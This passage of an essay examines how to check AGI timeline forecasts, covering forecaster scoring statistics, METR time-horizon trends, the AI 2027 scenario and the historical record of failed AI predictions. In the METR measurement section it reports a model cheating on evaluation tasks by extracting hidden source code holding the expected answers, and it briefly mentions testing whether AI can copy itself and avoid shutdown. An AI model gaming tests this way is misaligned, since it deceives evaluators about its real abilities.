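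A checker can record each repetition with its own deadline, but she shouldn't count repetitions that cover overlapping years as independent evidence. Suppose A repeats the claim every January from 2027 to 2037, and AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2046. All eleven predictions have failed, but together they cover only twenty years. A's yearly rate gave twenty years without AGI a 4 per cent chance and B's gave it 64 per cent, so the evidence favours B by 16 to 1. Treating the eleven failures as independent would inflate that to more than four million to one.

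### How many questions it takes

Suppose a checker suspects that a forecaster is overconfident, and that events to which he gives a 70 per cent chance happen only 60 per cent of the time. Ten such forecasts are too few to test this. Even if she is right, there is a 38 per cent chance that at least seven of the ten events will happen, in which case he won't look overconfident.

To do the job properly, she has to decide how often she is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5 per cent risk of accusing a forecaster whose 70 per cent is accurate and an 80 per cent chance of catching one whose true rate is 60. The number of independent questions she needs is roughly

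> [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 136

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5 per cent and 80 per cent. If she starts by presuming that the rate is 60 and asks for proof that it is 70, the answer is 142, so about 140 is a fair figure. Out of 140 events, she would expect 98 to happen if the forecaster is right and 84 if he isn't, and she would draw the line at about 89. The arrival of AGI supplies one question out of the 140.

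Comparing two forecasters is just as demanding. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, an article by an employee of Metaculus, describes a simulation in which one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and others see it with random errors. A forecaster whose estimates were off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect forecaster in about 24 per cent of 50-question contests. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference in less than half of the contests.

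Estimates of how many questions a checker needs vary because they concern different gaps in skill. Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, says it takes around 100 questions to separate consistently accurate people from lucky ones. Collecting that much evidence took the project nine months. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions. Identifying skill is even harder when the checker picks the winner of a large tournament, since someone in it will have been lucky. Aldous's *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) argues that such a winner is less likely than people assume to be one of the tournament's most accurate forecasters.

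All these figures assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. If a laboratory finds a better way to train its models, scores may jump on a dozen benchmarks in the same year, and everyone who expected fast progress will be right a dozen times for one reason. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* calls this an unsolved problem in judging forecasters and proposes giving related questions less weight. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of just 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, 140 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and adding thousands more would never bring the total above ten.

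Forecasting questions in general are plentiful. Bosse and his colleagues produced theirs in less than a week, and they estimate that their software also judged the outcomes correctly about 95 per cent of the time. But those questions came due within three months and were mostly about current affairs, not science or technology. A checker could use them to test whether A is good at predicting court rulings and ceasefires, but would then have to assume that the same skill applies to AGI.

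### From short questions to AGI

Most people who make public claims about AGI don't have a record that anyone could score. Muehlhauser studied old forecasts of events at least ten years away and found that the forecasters had rarely said how confident they were, and had often been too imprecise for anyone to judge whether they were right. The forecasts by the executives in the first section are little easier to check. Hassabis did accept a probability for a dated event, but it was 50 per cent, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

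Even where forecasters have track records, those records may not help readers decide whom to believe about the distant future. The 2022 tournament that included the question about Bostrom was partly designed to test this. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and some about the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 questions to come due. The institute sorted participants into quarters by their accuracy on those questions and compared their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-term views were all close to zero. The comparison covered risks, not dates for AGI, but it doesn't support the idea that better short-range forecasters share a view of the future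 that everyone else should adopt.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were also almost equally accurate overall, although the experts had done better on AI. Individual participants in both groups failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Someone can therefore earn a good score by expecting the world to stay much as it is. If B forecasts this way, he will do well every year until the one in which AGI arrives. We cannot tell from a high score on such questions whether he has thought carefully about AGI or would have said "20 per cent" about anything dramatic.

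A supporter of scoring can reply that two years is a short test, and that more of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. Those results will show whether people who were accurate over two years were also accurate over eight, which would be much better evidence about a forecast for 2036. Until then, a poor record is more informative than a good one. If only half the events to which A gave 80 per cent have happened, across hundreds of varied questions, a reader has good reason to discount her 80 per cent for AGI. An excellent record would show that she uses probabilities carefully, but not that she understands AI.

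### Grading people on each other's answers

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to grade forecasts without waiting for an outcome. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two separate groups and asks everyone the same question. Each person's reward depends on how close their answer is to the other group's median. A panel could answer a question about AGI in 2036 and be graded the same afternoon.

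Rewarding forecasters for guessing what others will say can give them a reason to seek the truth. Karger and his colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. Once they have all settled on one of these answers, none of them gains by changing it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, they have to do the work too in order to match her.

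The method worked well in a June 2021 experiment. Karger and his colleagues asked 1,284 people online to predict ten quantities for the end of that month, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and Covid cases in India. They told one group that Brier scores would decide who won a $100 bonus, a second (the reciprocal group) that closeness to a panel of superforecasters would decide it, and a third that a random draw would. On a scale where lower numbers mean smaller errors, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the random-draw group. On a second measure, which took account of how uncertain people said they were, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

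This result depends on the superforecasters, who earned their reputation by predicting events that later happened. They were also the most accurate group in the experiment (median −0.87), so people who tried to match their answers were aiming close to the truth. No panel has a comparable record on AGI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still recommend the method for long-range questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, as a supplement to ordinary scoring, but they acknowledge that any gain in knowledge might extend only one to five years ahead.

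Critics object that the method rewards agreement rather than truth. Suppose A still believes her 80 per cent when she joins a panel, but expects the other group's median to be 30. If she wants only the prize, she should say 30. If she cares equally about the prize and the truth, the mathematical model that Karger and his colleagues use implies that she should say 55, halfway between the two. Their model avoids this conflict by assuming that everyone's information is correct on average, so that A's best guess about the world is also her best guess about the other group. But people who disagree about AGI think the other side is making a systematic mistake, and the model assumes that neither side is.

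Karger and his colleagues discuss several ways the method can go wrong. A forecaster who knows something that the other group doesn't will be tempted to ignore it. They suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the same fact, there is only a 0.5 per cent chance that they all miss it. That might work for an obscure article, but not for an unreleased model that only a laboratory's staff have seen, which could matter a great deal to a forecast of AGI. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on an answer beforehand, so the organisers would have to keep the members anonymous.

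In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid policies would save. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander was excited by the method but pointed out that forecasters could match published research by copying the best-known paper. Two teams could also agree because both had copied the same paper. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

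The same forecasters also predicted total deaths, which people could check later. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. So careful people with excellent records, whom the organisers had rewarded for matching one another, could be wrong by a factor of almost three only a year ahead. Their policy rankings may still have been right, since a forecaster can misjudge the size of an epidemic but know which measures work best.

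The 2022 tournament also paid people for predicting one another's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the participants who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This could mean that the lower estimates are more reliable, or that people find it easier to predict a crowd whose opinions they share.

Alexander describes another approach, in which forecasters predict what later forecasters will think. In 2027, for example, A and B could each predict what probability a betting market will give in December 2029 that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. The market would have three more years of evidence by then, so its estimate would be harder to copy than the opinions of today's panel, and the forecasters could be scored seven years before the deadline. But A would still be predicting other people's beliefs,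 and the market could be wrong. If the market moved towards A's view because AI systems had started to do things that she expected and B didn't, a checker could have asked both forecasters about those things in 2027.

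## The case for testing a forecast's grounds early

A forecast of AGI by the end of 2036 usually rests on a view of how AI progresses, and that view also has implications for 2027 and 2028. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance at 80 per cent because she thinks AI systems will keep taking on longer tasks. She should then be able to predict how long those tasks will be in two years, and a checker can compare her prediction with measurements long before 2036.

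Few people who name a date offer anything like this. Anthropic has said it expects extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but criticises it for being imprecise and for lacking intermediate predictions. The post makes the prediction more precise, considers what would have to happen first for it to come true, and puts the chance at about 6 per cent.

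### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known interim measurement is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it.

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as possible, and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

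The AI system then attempts each task six times, and the staff fit a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

> p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, p is the chance of success and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

METR first put h, the 50 per cent horizon, at 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the model's 80 per cent horizon as 25 minutes. A curve through those two points would put the 99 per cent horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks, but the calculation suggests that the tasks GPT-5 can do reliably are much shorter than its 50 per cent horizon.

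A system with a two-hour horizon can also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a doubling time to a date

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the 50 per cent horizon: 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024.

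Anyone can turn these into dates. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, or five and a third hours. A month of work is about 160 hours, which is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings.

| Doubling time | Days needed for 4.9 doublings | When AI reaches month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days (since 2024) | 435 | February 2027 |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 642 | August 2027 |
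| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 964 | July 2028 |

The fastest and slowest trends come from overlapping data, yet the dates they give are 17 months apart. The gap is wider for longer tasks. For a task that takes a working year of 2,000 hours, the dates are December 2027 and mid-2030.

Whether the fast trend will last depends on why progress sped up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model on its successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. Someone who expects the fast trend to last until 2030 should be able to explain what will sustain it.

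Caution doesn't always favour the slower trend, though. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast, made early in 2026, of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The author concluded that the forecast had been too low. Simple trend lines also beat most forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, so extrapolation is worth considering even when nobody can fully explain the trend.

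### How good the measurements are

METR knows least about the long tasks that matter most to these dates. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and the other lengths are estimates. Its 95 per cent range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a difference of 2.1 doublings. That difference alone moves the date for month-long tasks by six months on the fast trend and by more than thirteen months on the slow one.

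*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons changed much more. METR ignores failed human attempts, and taking them into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, shifting all the dates together without changing the slope.

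Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both of METR's faster trends include much of that easier range, because the horizon was still around five minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024. But the horizon kept growing quickly beyond that range, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days.

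Cheating caused the largest discrepancy. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated such attempts. The estimate is higher if they count as successes rather than failures.

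By the highest figure, AI had passed month-long tasks eight months before even the fast trend predicted. By the lowest, OpenAI's model was no better than Claude Opus 4.6 had been in February. So a forecaster who publishes an interim prediction about time horizons has to say how the judge should score cheating. She also needs a test with longer tasks, because METR warns that its January task set is unreliable for measurements above 16 hours.

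METR published an updated time horizon plot on 20 November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of those evaluations useful.

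### AI 2027 and its grade

The most detailed interim predictions are in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes AI progress month by month. In the scenario, AI systems become better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows within the year.

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's five authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, knowing that each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. The scenario was therefore not a plain statement of what they thought would happen, though its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The detail also gives a checker many predictions that come due early.

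In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If that ratio held, the superhuman programmers predicted for 23 months after publication would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028. The forecast might then be right about what would happen, though wrong about the year.

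The single figure hides errors in opposite directions. In a comment published by Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that the 80 per cent score for company finances averaged two predictions. AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, while their valuations were behind it. After the grading, revenue moved further ahead and valuations roughly caught up, so the same method would have given a different grade a few months later.

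The lowest score was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The grader attributes this mostly to a revised estimate of where uplift had started. AI Futures Project says the forecasters set their figure for early 2025 before METR published a study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. By late 2025, the forecasters thought uplift had only reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year. Part of the apparent slowness therefore came from a mistake about how much AI was already speeding up research in April 2025, which a fact-checker could in principle have found that month.

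Forecasters who grade their own work can show which parts failed, and they lose some credibility if they report a bad result, as the *AI 2027* team did. But they also choose which predictions to include, how to combine them and what to do about a wrong starting value. Someone who thinks uplift matters more than revenue could weight it more heavily and get a lower grade. Because *AI 2027* and the grades are public, a critic can redo the work, which isn't possible with a vague remark at a conference.

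### titotal's criticism

In June 2025, a critic who writes as titotal had already examined the reasoning behind the dates in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, after going through the group's code and written explanation. He mainly criticised the assumption, used in many of the model's simulations, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

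An assumption like that sets a date almost by itself. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes four and a half, and so on, the total for infinitely many doublings is

> 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years, whatever its length today. Suppose AI needs ten doublings to reach some target. That takes about 33 months. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, AI would need twenty doublings, but they would take only 44 months. With a constant five-month doubling time, the same change would delay the target by 50 months. titotal's objection was that a model so insensitive to present abilities draws very little of its answer from METR's data. He also found that a curve the authors had shown to the public did not match the one in their model.

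Lifland replied that some of these criticisms were right, and the group corrected errors and revised the model. He defended faster-than-exponential growth with two conceptual arguments. The skills needed for a two-month project may differ little from those for a one-month project, so later doublings could be easier than early ones. And if an AI system could one day do tasks of any length, its horizon would be infinite, which steady exponential growth never reaches.

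Those arguments make some speeding up plausible, but they don't establish the 10 per cent figure. titotal's criticism is strong evidence that the model could not support a precise date, and it was available two months after publication, before any of the important predictions had been tested against events. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will come, since flaws in an argument for 2027 don't show that a later date such as 2045 is right. AI Futures Project released a substantially new model in December 2025.

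### A study of the feedback loop

Both *AI 2027* and the argument Amodei made at Davos depend on AI speeding up AI research. In November 2026, after an 11-week investigation, METR reported on whether this was happening at Amodei's company, Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, so either they overestimated the gain or most of it was lost between an individual's work and the finished model.

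In February, Kokotajlo's group graded the *AI 2027* scenario at 65 per cent of its predicted pace. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, later put the measured speed-up several months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo himself wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. The February grade and the new comparison don't strictly contradict each other, because the grade covered many measures and the comparison covers one. Still, anyone who had declared the scenario refuted in February would have had reason to reconsider by November.

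Outsiders can't check the study because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR says it is confident that training compute did not grow faster, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. For now, a checker can report that evaluators with unusual access think the feedback has begun, and that nobody outside can reproduce their estimate.

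### Questions chosen to change minds

A measurement helps to settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different results, or if the same result would bring their views closer together. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions of this kind in an "adversarial collaboration", described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-two people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups. At the end, the median estimate was 20 per cent among the worried and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics.

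The participants also said how various events before 2030 would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics, who wanted a demonstration rather than a theory, would worry more if the answer was yes, and the others would worry less if it was no. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5 per cent, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

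The two groups largely agreed that very capable AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90 per cent that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and they could have learned little about that from measurements of task length. Near-term questions might be more useful in a dispute about dates, although this study can't show that.

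Some evidence suggests that people who disagree about when AGI will arrive also make different short-term predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025 than those who expected it later. These predictions could be checked within the year. But Epoch AI points out that people can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about dates because they interpret the scores differently. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work.

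The institute's conditional trees are a more systematic way to find informative questions. An interviewer asks an expert which event in the next few years would most change her view, then which later event would change it most if the first happened, and which would if it didn't. McCaslin and colleagues had eight superforecasters estimate how much each answer would affect their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. By their estimates, the average question due by 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The sample was small, though, and even the more informative questions may change a forecast only slightly.

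A and B could use the same method. Suppose the question is whether AI will succeed at month-long software tasks half the time by the end of 2028.

| | Chance of a yes | AGI by 2036 if yes | AGI by 2036 if no | AGI by 2036 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| B | 25% | 35% | 15% | 20% |

A and B are 60 points apart today. Either answer would narrow the gap to 49 points, with B moving more after a yes and A moving more after a no.

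Writing the numbers down also lets readers check them for consistency before 2028. Each person's present forecast must equal the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by the chance of each answer. For A, that is 0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 64 = 80. If she said that a yes would raise her forecast to 90 but a no would leave it at 80, her numbers would be inconsistent, because the average would be 88, not 80. People make the same mistake when they treat every success as proof that AGI is near and every failure as a temporary setback.

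### What a hit or a miss can show

If AI reaches month-long tasks when METR's trend predicts, that supports a prediction of AGI only to the extent that success on those tasks carries over to other work. METR gives reasons to doubt that it does. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes someone new to it, like a freelance contractor, so an experienced employee could do an eight-hour task in less time. The tasks cover a few technical fields, and time horizons in other fields may differ by orders of magnitude. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing work that can't be scored automatically. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

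Companies have begun to publish figures on how well AI agents do real work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

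Fitting METR's type of curve to those figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every five months and would reach month-long research tasks in the spring of 2029. This is a rough estimate because there are only two data points for each month, but it suggests that AI performance on real work is improving at a pace between METR's fast and slow trends, from a much lower starting point.

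Naam is more pessimistic because he measures the length of real tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. He estimates about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting its figures upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. A constant gap of 33 times would put real tasks only about five doublings behind the benchmark, or 15 months on METR's fastest trend, which would delay AGI without casting much doubt on it. Naam's more important claim is that the gap widened between June and October. If it keeps widening, benchmark results could follow METR's trend perfectly and still be of little use for predicting when AI will do most people's jobs.

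Benchmark scores can also understate AI's progress. A forecaster who graded her predictions for 2025 on the blog Planned Obsolescence had expected somewhat higher benchmark scores than AI achieved, but much less revenue than AI companies earned. If A thinks AGI will show up in the economy, she should make interim predictions about the economy as well as about benchmarks.

A missed prediction needs similar care. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and he revised his expectations for AGI. Commenters in the thread that tdo started thought the same result counted strongly against *AI 2027*, whose curve put the 80 per cent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes.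 Both milestones were reached months late. Claude Opus 4.6, six months after GPT-5, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, and Naam gives an 80 per cent horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

Greenblatt was still right to revise in August, on the evidence he had. A miss lowers the probability of the earliest dates most, because there is less time left to catch up, and it may hardly affect a forecast for 2036. It damages the longer forecast more if it reveals a lasting obstacle, such as a kind of judgement that doesn't improve as models get better at coding. A forecaster can make that distinction testable by saying in advance which misses she would treat as delays and which would make her give up the argument. For example, A might say that she will cut her 80 per cent to 50 if METR's staff still find no AI-designed evaluation useful by the end of 2028.

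## What the record of AI forecasts shows

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed. A fact-checker could use this record to correct today's forecasts if past ones usually erred in one direction, or to give more weight to the kinds of forecaster who have done better. Either way, she has to assume that accuracy on forecasts that have come due is evidence of accuracy about AGI.

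The record is lopsided, however. If AGI arrives in 2040, the only AGI forecasts that can come due before then are those that named an earlier date, and all of them will fail. We would therefore expect a long list of failures whether forecasters were far too optimistic or their dates were scattered evenly around the right one.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known failed prediction. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to 1965, when it appeared in a book of his essays, but Muehlhauser (2016), a study of old AI forecasts, dates it to 1960. That would make the deadline 1980 instead of 1985, but no machine came close by either date.

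Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But people could keep that advantage even if machines could do every job, because comparative advantage depends on who is relatively better at a task. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) gives the standard example of a person who is better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work, but should leave the secretarial work to the colleague if her lead in management is larger. Simon did predict machines that could do any work, and he was wrong, though the context shows that he didn't predict mass unemployment. Langlois thinks the essay's other predictions, about how people and machines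 would divide up work, have held up remarkably well.

In a famous 1970 quotation, *Life* magazine had Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied having said it. According to Muehlhauser, the article contained other plain errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing, and a researcher who had spent time with the reporter said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. A fact-checker who counts this as a failed forecast by Minsky may be blaming him for something a journalist made up.

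The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. In eight years his predicted date had moved 16 years later, and even the end of his 1970 range, 2004, has long passed.

One early survey is also old enough to judge. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists said in 1972 when they expected computers to have adult human-level intelligence. Of these, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent said more than 50. The median respondent therefore expected it by 2022 at the latest. By most definitions that was too early, and the 42 per cent were right. But if Agüera y Arcas is right that the first large language models were AGI, the group that said 20 to 50 years was right.

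### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between experts' predictions were common. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed.

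Armstrong and Sotala also rejected the popular suspicion that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan. They found more support for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. About a third of expert predictions (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. Predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failures.

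The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread the column for how each person arrived at a prediction, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups because they sometimes gave reasons and sometimes relied on their own authority. Armstrong then used an edited version of the data to compare four groups.

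| Who made the prediction | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People working on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, though the groups were small. This may be because the AGI researchers knew more about the subject, or because optimists are more likely to choose that work.

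In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but argued that the broader conclusion still held, because experts disagree widely, many predictions have failed, and nobody predicting AGI gets the prompt feedback that psychologists have found helps people become good at judgements. The lack of feedback is the best reason for doubt. Wide disagreement shows that most of the experts must be wrong, but one group may still be right. The failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because only predictions that were too early could have failed by 2012. Resembling failed predictions doesn't count against a new one either. If AGI arrives in 2040, someone who said "twenty years" in 2020 will have been right, even though people said the same in 1960.

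The sample is also weak evidence of what AI researchers in general expected. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in the edited data came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

Papers can keep repeating a finding for years after it is withdrawn. In 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeated the claim that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, ten years after Grace and Sotala had explained the error.

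### Radiologists and computer code

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten, a period that has just ended.

Hospitals would have been short of radiologists if they had followed Hinton's advice. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, although it used AI widely. Hinton told the paper that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This only partly answers his critics, because he had also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't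 looked down yet, which his audience could reasonably have taken as a prediction about jobs.

The narrower claim is harder to judge because he didn't say which images or which radiologists. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, breast screening with AI support found at least as many cancers as ordinary screening, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. But radiologists still read the scans, and mammograms are only part of their work. No trial seems to have shown that AI alone does better than radiologists across all types of scan. So the five-year claim failed, and the ten-year claim holds at best for some kinds of image.

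Amodei's claim about computer code had a much shorter deadline. On 10 March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that in three to six months we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions, so his forecast did not mean that 90 per cent of programmers would lose their jobs.

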